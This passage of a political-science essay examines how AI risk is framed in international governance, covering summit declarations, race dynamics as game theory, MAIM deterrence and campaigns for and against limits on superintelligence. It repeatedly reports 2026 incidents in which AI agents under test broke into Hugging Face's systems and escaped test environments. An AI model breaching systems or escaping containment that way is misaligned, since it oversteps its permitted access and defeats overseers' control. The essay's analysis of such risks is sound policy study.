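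By the end of the New Delhi summit, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed its declaration, which contained no concrete commitments. The United States, Britain, China and Russia were among them (ThePrint, 2026). The same American administration had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier, so a change of president cannot explain the reversal. Washington probably preferred a text about growth and voluntary cooperation to one about inclusion and sustainability, though India's importance to American diplomacy may also have played a part.

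Constructivists could describe the sequence of summits as a change in how governments understood the issue. A simpler explanation is that the membership changed. The number of endorsing countries tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, and most of the newcomers have no company that builds frontier models. Their governments have more to gain from access to AI than from supervising laboratories in California. Each host also chose the summit's name and drafted its agenda. These explanations overlap with the constructivist one, since someone still has to persuade the other governments that the meeting is about access, but the declarations alone cannot show that any government changed its beliefs.

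It is too early to tell whether the incidents of summer 2026 moved the frame back towards loss of control. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was close to what the signatories at Bletchley had worried about. Governments had not held another summit in the series by early October 2026, so there is no newer declaration to compare. If the frame has moved back, we should expect the next declaration to mention control of AI systems again and to assign duties to the companies that develop them. A longer paragraph on "trust" would be weaker evidence of that shift.

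### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many people who use the ethics frame see the existential frame as a competitor. In 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo worried in *Nature* that exaggerated fears about the future of AI were drawing attention from systems already in use. In June 2023, the journal's editors urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public assesses risk, replies that the larger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention. This argument defends the existential frame but does not show that the frame is harmless to other causes.

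Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the accusation that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Between February and June 2024 they ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation) or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the tone consistent across groups.

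The existential headlines raised participants' belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Belief in AI's immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though it should have fallen if the distraction argument were right. The increase in the third experiment was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. In every group of that experiment, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

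One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, enough for several to look significant by chance, and the corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold. They repeated the measurement in the third experiment with 4,800 people and found a difference of 0.11 in the other direction, which was indistinguishable from zero, so the earlier result was probably a fluke.

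These experiments are good evidence of what readers think shortly after seeing a few headlines, but the distraction argument is often about how institutions divide their time and money. A participant can rate every danger as serious, whereas a minister has limited hours and a research funder has a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The experiments also sampled Americans and Britons, so they cannot show whether those groups' worries crowd out the worries of people elsewhere, such as Kenyans. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' talk of existential risk encourages investment in the digital economy while people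 in the global South bear the harms, and it mentions misinformation in Kenya among those already happening.

It is also hard to show that existential warnings distract institutions from AI's present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into its premises and questions whether such warnings caused the boom in AI investment that critics attribute to them. ChatGPT may be a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. The paper accepts that warnings could distract when speakers discuss only abstract future systems and explicitly play down present harms.

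The summit declarations are a small test of the institutional claim that the existential frame crowds out ethics, because space and time at a summit are scarce. This should have happened at Bletchley, where the existential frame was strongest, yet the governments there listed fairness, bias and privacy among the issues they had to address. By the time of Paris, the warning about catastrophe had gone. The frames may well compete for room on official agendas, but over these three years the existential frame became less prominent, and talk of growth and access took much of its place.

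Campaigners who want action on extreme risks may have reason to talk about present ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. They report that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, so they have a practical interest in finding messages that work. Their claim is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's, since a headline may convince readers that AI could cause a catastrophe without making them want to act.

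### Whether talk of a race creates one

Critics of the race frame make the stronger claim that it helps bring about what it describes. CSET's *Mainframes*, an earlier study in the same project as *Contending Frames*, warned that perceptions of an AI arms race could discourage cooperation, make miscalculation more likely and lead great powers to neglect safety. Wendt similarly argues that states' distrust of one another helps create the security dilemma.

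Whether this can happen depends on what each government would do if it trusted the other. Suppose two governments must each decide whether to restrain their AI companies or race. Each values mutual restraint at 4, racing while the other holds back at 3, a race between them at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. A government that believes its rival will show restraint with probability *p* can expect 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from racing. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above two-thirds.

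In this game, which game theorists call an assurance game or stag hunt, speeches can start a race. If they lower each government's estimate of *p* from 0.75 to 0.6, both will race, although both would have preferred mutual restraint and the technology has not changed. Each will then take the other's behaviour as proof that the speeches were right.

Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, because the winner could dominate the loser. The expected value of racing becomes 2 + 3*p*, which is higher than 4*p* for every possible value of *p*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both governments will race however much they trust each other, and speeches can neither cause nor stop the race. Realists who reply that the race frame merely describes real incentives are in effect saying that governments are in a prisoner's dilemma.

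Describing AI as an existential threat affects which game governments think they are playing. If governments believe that a hurried winner would probably lose control of its own system, they will value racing alone much less than the prisoner's dilemma assumes, perhaps less than mutual restraint. In that case they are playing an assurance game, in which each will hold back if it trusts the others to do the same. The debate over loss of control is therefore also about whether rivalry between great powers can end in restraint.

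The race frame has a basis in real competition. Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, examined how the arms-race narrative arose and concluded that rivalry over AI is evident but is not a classic arms race. A 2025 forum in the journal *Geopolitics*, *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races*, proposes that there are several overlapping competitions in which AI assists, such as those in cyber warfare, air warfare and nuclear deterrence. Governments may well face a prisoner's dilemma in one of these fields and an assurance game in another.

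Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), summarise a study of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. The papers only partly fit the idea of an arms race, in which governments would treat AI as a weapon, pursue it for security and assume that one side's gain is the other's loss. Their drafters used both zero-sum language and the language of shared gains, combined security with economic and status motives, and usually described AI as a key technology for national prosperity. Schmid and colleagues therefore prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race", for a competition over technological leadership that still depends on cross-border cooperation.

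This finding weakens the claim that governments are locked into an arms race, but it is limited evidence about the effects of describing AI as a race. Schmid and colleagues write that talk of a race is meant to create reality as well as describe it. Reading strategy papers can support a judgement about what their drafters intended, but it cannot show that the words changed anyone's behaviour. The papers they quote also date mainly from 2017 to 2021, and they note that American policy has moved towards closer ties between state and industry since 2025.

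That shift is the best recent evidence for a self-fulfilling race, but the evidence is mixed. CERRE's account suggests that the wish to beat China has brought American policy closer to the Chinese model of state direction, as one would expect if the race frame shaped policy. But a spiral requires both sides to respond, and CERRE describes Chinese policy as consistent since 2017, with the emphasis now widening from developing AI to spreading it through the economy. Beijing may have been racing all along, or may not have thought of it as a race, but either way American rhetoric did not visibly change its course. Officials in Washington may also have wanted industrial policy for other reasons and used the race to justify it. *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, an article on the political science blog The Loop, interprets the plans that both countries published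 in July 2025 mainly as attempts to set the agenda.

The Cold War offers a clearer example of a false belief about a race helping to produce a real one. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, but the United States still went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the decade catching up. Realists can answer that the Soviet Union would have built its missiles anyway, and there is no way to test this.

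An experiment could test one step in this argument. Researchers could show some participants headlines about an AI race with China, then ask all participants whether they would support limits on AI if China accepted the same limits and if it did not. If the race frame works by destroying trust, it should reduce support for a joint agreement because participants no longer expect China to keep it. If it only reminds people of an incentive they already recognise, it should reduce support for acting alone but have little effect on support for a verified agreement. Hoes and Gilardi included no race headlines, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

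The race frame seems to have less influence outside Washington and Beijing. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge University, disputes the idea of a zero-sum contest between two superpowers. In a related analysis, Bennett School researchers (2026) examined 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies over ten years. Based on the race narrative, they expected the institutions to split along geopolitical lines, but they found different approaches to shared priorities. Such agreement is easy to reach because the documents seldom oblige a government to give anything up. Still, it shows that officials in many countries can discuss AI at length without describing it as a race.

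### Racing for the sake of safety

Some of the most influential arguments about AI combine the existential and race frames. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States must stay well ahead of China partly because a comfortable lead would give it time to make superintelligence safe. AI companies have made a similar case for themselves. Anthropic has said that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who care about safety to be at the frontier than to leave it to others. America's AI Action Plan likewise includes research on understanding and controlling AI systems among its measures for winning the race.

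Those who argue this way see AI as an existential threat and propose winning the innovation race as the remedy. This appeals to politicians, who can take the danger seriously without asking their own industry to stop. The argument also depends on determinism, because building a dangerous technology first makes sense only if someone is certain to build it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) combines the frames differently. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement on extinction, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the AI data company Scale AI. They begin their account of strategic competition with the realist premise that states must look after their own security because there is no central authority above them. But they conclude that racing for dominance endangers everyone, because a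 state that hurries may lose control of its AI, and one that keeps control would threaten its rivals' survival.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence. If a state makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, its rivals can sabotage the project, first by covert means such as cyberattacks that spoil the training of a model and, in the extreme, by physical attacks on data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter states from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They also propose measures to keep AI chips and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists, but still want states to compete by manufacturing chips at home and adopting AI in their economies and armed forces.

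Hendrycks and colleagues are unusually open about choosing a frame. They reject comparisons of AI with electricity, ordinary software and the printing press because these leave out the danger to national security, and they prefer comparisons with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies. A government that thought of AI as being like electricity would probably want as much of it as possible, as quickly as possible. The nuclear comparison instead makes espionage, export controls and threats of sabotage look like normal policy. It also makes some gentler remedies look naive, such as voluntary pauses by industry, which Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss as unable to change the situation.

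Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as a description of the position the AI superpowers are already in. A constructivist would notice how much shared understanding it needs. Rivals have to agree, at least tacitly, on what counts as a bid for dominance, or one government will treat another's routine training run as a reason to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues partly acknowledge this, listing defining thresholds and signalling intent among the hard problems and recommending clearly communicated steps of escalation. If governments came to accept such thresholds, they would have something close to a norm against certain AI projects, enforced by fear of sabotage. But governments that expected sabotage without agreeing on thresholds would have a motive to hide and fortify their data centres, which would make any thresholds harder to verify.

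Aschenbrenner's kind of argument has a different weakness. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to slow down when a system looks dangerous and let the rival catch up. People who have justified every step by the need to stay ahead will find that hard to do, and their rivals can use the same reasoning to justify catching up. If a leader sincerely holds this view, observers should therefore see it slow down when its own tests reveal a serious danger, even if it loses part of its lead.

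## Who campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and who campaigns against them

A frame spreads only if people with an audience keep using it. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norm entrepreneurs need an organisation to work from and something that makes officials listen to them, usually expertise or moral standing. Entrepreneurs also need a frame that makes their remedy look sensible and allies inside governments, because only governments can pass laws and sign treaties. The people who want limits on advanced AI differ in how much of each they have.

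| Group | Platform | Why officials might listen | Usual frame | Allies inside states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Open letters and the press | Expertise | Existential threat | Former leaders, some legislators |
| Campaign organisations | Paid staff, petitions, online video makers | Signs of public support | Existential threat, joined to work and family | Legislators in several countries |
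| Religious authorities | Churches and the Vatican's diplomats | Moral standing | Ethics | Governments that have relations with the Vatican |
| Company leaders and staff | Their companies | Expertise, and control of the systems in question | Existential threat, often joined to the race | Ministers and UN officials who meet them directly |

The norms that campaigners for limits propose range from prohibiting superintelligence to slowing AI development, requiring tests, or drawing red lines around particular uses. Political scientists call opponents of these norms "norm antipreneurs", actors who defend the existing order against a proposed norm. Antipreneurs have the easier task, because companies can keep building what they like if neither side wins the argument.

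It is hard to tell what any campaign has achieved, because the incidents of summer 2026 alarmed officials who may never have read an open letter. The best evidence of influence is when an official adopts a campaign's draft or vocabulary, or when a company does what campaigners asked and cites the campaigners' reasons.

### Letters, red lines and declarations

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the first of the well-known letters, which asked AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months. None of the major companies did so, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, and Elon Musk, the most prominent signatory, was quietly founding an AI company at the time.

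Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. Its organisers had the more modest aim of making it easier for people to voice concern about the worst dangers. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded publicly and announced the Bletchley summit about a week later. But he had met the heads of the leading AI companies before the statement appeared, so it was only part of the reason for his actions.

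Later campaigns said more about remedies. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* opened in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI systems must never do, or people must never do with them, and to enforce the agreement. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Signatories from China include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the company Z.ai. Another signatory is Kate Crawford, who warned in 2016 that fears about future AI were drawing attention from present harms.

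The organisers attracted this range of people partly by not endorsing any particular red line, so someone who cares only about surveillance can sign beside someone who fears extinction. They leave the choice of red lines to talks between scientists and diplomats, and offer examples that run from nuclear launch decisions to the protection of children. Several of these graft a new norm onto an existing one. The organisers point out, for instance, that China and the United States have already agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions. If Finnemore and Sikkink are right that clear norms do better, the campaign has put off its hardest task, which is agreeing on specific limits. When the General Assembly met again in September 2026, the nearest thing to an agreement was a declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must stay under human control.

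More than 90 organisations have also signed the Global Call, but Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International are not among them. Carpenter found that a cause usually needs the backing of a "gatekeeper", a major organisation like these two. Human Rights Watch helped to found the campaign against killer robots, while people worried about superintelligence have mostly built their own organisations.

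The Future of Life Institute's next letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, was more precise. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, said that it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. In effect, it would shift the burden of proof from critics, who now have to show that a system is dangerous, to its makers, who would have to show that it is safe, as drug companies do with drugs. But the statement does not specify how many scientists make a consensus or who would measure public support.

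The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported more than 800 signatories on the first day. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction* soon reported more than 2,000, and within days Turning Point USA, a conservative organisation, reported more than 29,000. By June 2026 the institute listed 134,015. These totals include both Nobel laureates and members of the public, and when the total was 71,390, it included 5,000 names from another group's petition.

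Who signed probably matters more than how many did. The signatories included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The institute said it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Granovetter's model helps explain why this might work. A Republican senator who privately worries about AI may keep quiet until he sees others on his own side speak, and Bannon's signature would influence him more than those of another thousand professors.

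The institute also uses polls. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64 per cent of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe, and that 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, then the institute's president, concluded that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not support this, because people who did not support the status quo may not object to a race, or may have no opinion.

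Tegmark did not expect the heads of AI companies to sign the statement. He hoped to stigmatise the race enough that the American government would intervene. It has not done so, but legislators have taken up the statement's demand. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former British minister, cited that demand at the start of his own argument for a moratorium in February 2026, during the New Delhi summit.

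In March 2026 the institute and its allies published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which repeats the call to prohibit superintelligence and adds some thirty other principles, including off-switches, protection for children, criminal penalties for some executives and no legal personhood for AI. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed it. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, supported its spirit and added a statement on workers' rights, in which it urged people not to concede that AI adoption is inevitable. This challenges the determinism in most official documents on AI.

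The declaration ties superintelligence to jobs, childhood and faith, which gives many more people a reason to join but also makes it easier for politicians to adopt the popular parts and leave the rest. In the same month, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. This change can be traced to the institute, but it has nothing to do with superintelligence.

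The scientists' most recent letter is the narrowest. In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, called for an international body to oversee advanced models. According to *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), they want it to ensure isolation from outside networks during tests, independent supervision of those tests, and a register of serious incidents that would eventually become public. They wrote because models had broken out of test environments over the summer. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, responded that the AI Act was already sufficient. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports that around the same time the Trump administration lifted a block on giving Britain's AI Security Institute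 early access to American models, but nothing connects that decision to the letter.

### One legislator at a time

ControlAI, a non-profit founded by Andrea Miotti, relies less on signatures from famous people. Its staff meet legislators individually, explain why researchers think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask them to publicly support a prohibition. They also supply a draft bill. Miotti describes sharing one with Republican and Democratic congressional offices in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*.

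Private briefings suit an unfamiliar subject because legislators can ask basic questions without looking foolish. Each legislator who then takes a public position makes it safer for others to do the same. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned, warning that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Three days later, according to Miotti, more than 70 British parliamentarians urged the prime minister to adopt ControlAI's bill, which the MP Alex Sobel had just introduced. So many politicians could hardly have formed a view on the bill in three days, so the briefings had probably prepared them and the resignation gave them a reason to act then.

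The bill's origin makes ControlAI's influence easier to trace than that of any open letter, but the extent of that influence is less clear. Seventy members is about one in twenty across the two Houses of Parliament, and a backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without the government's help. Miotti also has an interest in saying that the campaign is gaining momentum.

Lord Hunt, an ally of the campaign for limits inside the British legislature, cites ControlAI in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* and links its demand to things that British politicians are proud of, such as early rules for in vitro fertilisation and Britain's part in the treaties on chemical weapons and landmines. American allies have a similar role. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws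 on frontier AI called the summer's incidents a "warning shot". The incidents gave them a new argument for limits they already supported.

The Center for AI Safety has tried to reach large numbers of voters. It recruited online video makers who together have more than 300 million subscribers. In *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, Team Human asks the video makers' viewers to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and it uses American signatories' postcodes to send their names to their representatives. The center warned of a danger in 2023 without proposing a remedy, but it now proposes one.

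### Religious authorities

The Vatican first framed AI as an ethical issue. In 2020 its Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. The academy, Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian minister were the first to sign, promising AI that is transparent, inclusive, accountable, impartial, reliable and secure. Jewish and Muslim representatives signed in 2023, and leaders of several Asian religions signed in Hiroshima in 2024.

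Pakpahan and Ermansyah, in *The Rome Call and The Dynamics of Institutionalizing Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, apply Finnemore and Sikkink's norm life cycle to the Rome Call. They emphasise the role of companies, international organisations and civil society in spreading its principles, and find that resistance from key actors and unequal capacity among countries hinder that spread. The principles require little that would burden a large company, so a company's signature is weak evidence that the Vatican persuaded it.

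Pope Leo XIV has given the subject more prominence. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* responded to the industrial revolution in 1891. He said the Church now had to respond to another industrial revolution and to developments in AI that challenge human dignity, justice and labour. This is an ambitious example of grafting, since it connects AI to more than a century of Catholic teaching on wages, unions and the limits of the market. A Catholic politician who accepts that teaching has a reason to regulate AI, whatever their view of the risk of human extinction.

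Other religious figures have supported prohibition. Paolo Benanti, who has advised the papacy on AI, and the American evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. This is the language of taboo, and Moore can use it with voters who pay little attention to computer scientists. But it is hard to trace any AI law to religious leaders' statements, and the incidents of 2026 seem to have influenced legislators more.

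### Calls from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) listed 1,134 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) found 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

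The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not ask for a pause. They proposed a norm that people should be able to slow AI down if they need to. Few could object to that, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

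Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that none of the companies wanted to slow down alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that OpenAI had paused training its own models because of the Hugging Face breach, and that the industry might have to pace development so that society could adapt.

Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons, summarised in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, were that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved in a way that could be far more destructive in a stronger model. He warned that such agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage within six to twelve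 months.

Amodei proposed starting with outside evaluators who work inside each company with the access of an employee. They would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He added the condition that China must not overtake the United States and its allies in the meantime.

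Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is the clearest case of a call for restraint leading a rival company to make a new commitment. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but that research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei, by contrast, wanted capabilities themselves to improve more slowly. The industry's leaders agreed on the word "pacing" within days but meant different things by it, much as Krook and True would have predicted.

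The word also reached diplomats. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) records that ten days after the essay appeared, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to world leaders. Guterres had campaigned for controls on AI for years, but he seems to have taken this vocabulary from the companies. Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House that has no means of enforcement.

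*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out principles for legislation and lists what Anthropic has done voluntarily. It also describes how good practices spread among companies. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take an interest in the practice. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may praise the practice mainly because they want the job, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance. Either way, a company could adopt the practice to attract staff without coming to believe in it.

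Some insiders now question whether superintelligence is inevitable. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. He urged others in the industry to stop taking its arrival for granted and asking only how to make it safe. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by demanding that Congress pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Wang had not asked for a ban, but his warning gave her a better argument for one than an activist's would have, because he is an executive.

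### The case against limits

Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, think that limiting it is morally wrong. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI could improve medicine, science and almost everything else people value, and that it is a tool with no will of its own and so no wish to kill anyone. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* later that year, he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". By treating delay as a cause of death, Andreessen was proposing a rival norm, a duty to build, and not just defending the status quo.

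Amodei accepts part of this argument. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He and Andreessen disagree about how much danger a delay would remove. If AI could prevent a third of the about 60 million deaths each year, a one-year delay would lose 20 million lives. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Accelerationists reply that a delay would not lower the chance at all, because a careless rival would build advanced AI first, or that such percentages are guesses.

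Opponents of a pause have also argued that it would make AI more dangerous. Improve the News Foundation's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* summarises their reasoning that people learn to defend against misuse by working with real systems, and that it makes little sense to regulate something nobody has built. Amodei answers that researchers still have much to learn from existing models, and that another year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk. His answer depends on whether today's models fail in similar ways to stronger ones, which neither side can yet show.

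Accelerationists have a platform comparable to the campaigners'. In August 2025, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on American elections. One of its early targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI. A legislator considering a private briefing from ControlAI also has to consider the possible political consequences of taking a public position.

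Officials who reject global rules mainly cite sovereignty and rivalry. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". To an official who believes this, international limits would help whichever country cheats. But the administration is not united. Miotti quotes Vice President Vance telling AI companies to stop if they are "building Frankenstein".

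The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, also attacked the same essay, but as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for restrictions on chip exports makes this charge hard to dismiss. Antipreneurs can stop a norm even if they oppose it for different reasons. Washington feared losing its lead in AI, Beijing feared being kept from gaining one, and Virkkunen in Brussels thought existing law was enough.

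Researchers are the third group of opponents. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, refused to sign the October 2026 letter because he regards the recent incidents as engineering failures, not evidence of an existential threat. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy because there are no past cases or accepted theory to base them on. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend making society more resilient to many kinds of AI failure. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted actors, which they think would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors objected to the 2023 pause letter because they thought its talk of powerful digital minds was hype that helped AI companies. They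 wanted regulators to address exploited workers and biased systems instead.

These critics have a stronger case about probabilities than about capabilities. In October 2025 mathematicians could still mock OpenAI for claiming that ChatGPT had solved open problems when it had only found existing answers online. A year later Romero could cite a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as a sign of how far the leading companies had come. That makes very capable AI more plausible but does not establish that it would escape control. LeCun's diagnosis also conflicts less with the October letter than it appears to. If models escaped because engineers built poor test environments, the obvious fix is to isolate those environments, whatever one believes about the risk of extinction.

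### Whether self-interest discredits the companies

Many people suspect that AI companies call for restraint because it is profitable. Describing a product as dangerously powerful also advertises it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft for a possible public share offering when Amodei published his essay. Expensive safety rules may also keep out smaller competitors. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of regulatory capture (bending rules in its own favour).

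Amodei's proposals give his critics some support. If all companies slow down together, those in front, including Anthropic, keep their lead. Amodei also wants stricter controls on chips for China and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the output of a better one. Willison notes that Anthropic's name was absent from a July 2026 industry letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, although the company says it has never advocated banning them. The Pro-Human Declaration would make executives criminally liable for catastrophic harm, but none of the three steps in Amodei's September essay would. Aguirre also demands criminal liability, along with licences and a halt to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build ever better AI. If self-interest were shaping the companies' norm, one would expect the norm to be weakest where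 it would burden them most.

But self-interest explains some of the record poorly. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of Anthropic's rivals then urged their own companies to refuse the same uses. OpenAI's pause in training delayed products it could have sold. Even if both companies were protecting their reputations, somebody must value that kind of reputation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's standards are inadequate, concludes that the company sometimes makes a real sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

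Defenders of the companies can also reply that interested parties have often promoted norms that turned out to be good. The suffragists, for example, wanted the vote for themselves. After Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807, it pressed other countries to follow, partly because its planters did not want rivals to keep an advantage. The chemical company DuPont resisted limits on ozone-damaging gases until the late 1980s, then supported them when it expected to sell the substitutes. The resulting treaty has worked well.

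The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between moral campaigners and businesses that stand to profit "bootleggers and Baptists", after the two groups that favoured laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. In 2023 Marc Andreessen used the phrase to discredit AI regulation, casting company heads as the bootleggers. But Yandle argued that such laws pass because both groups want them. An alliance with companies may therefore help a norm spread, though it risks letting them write its details.

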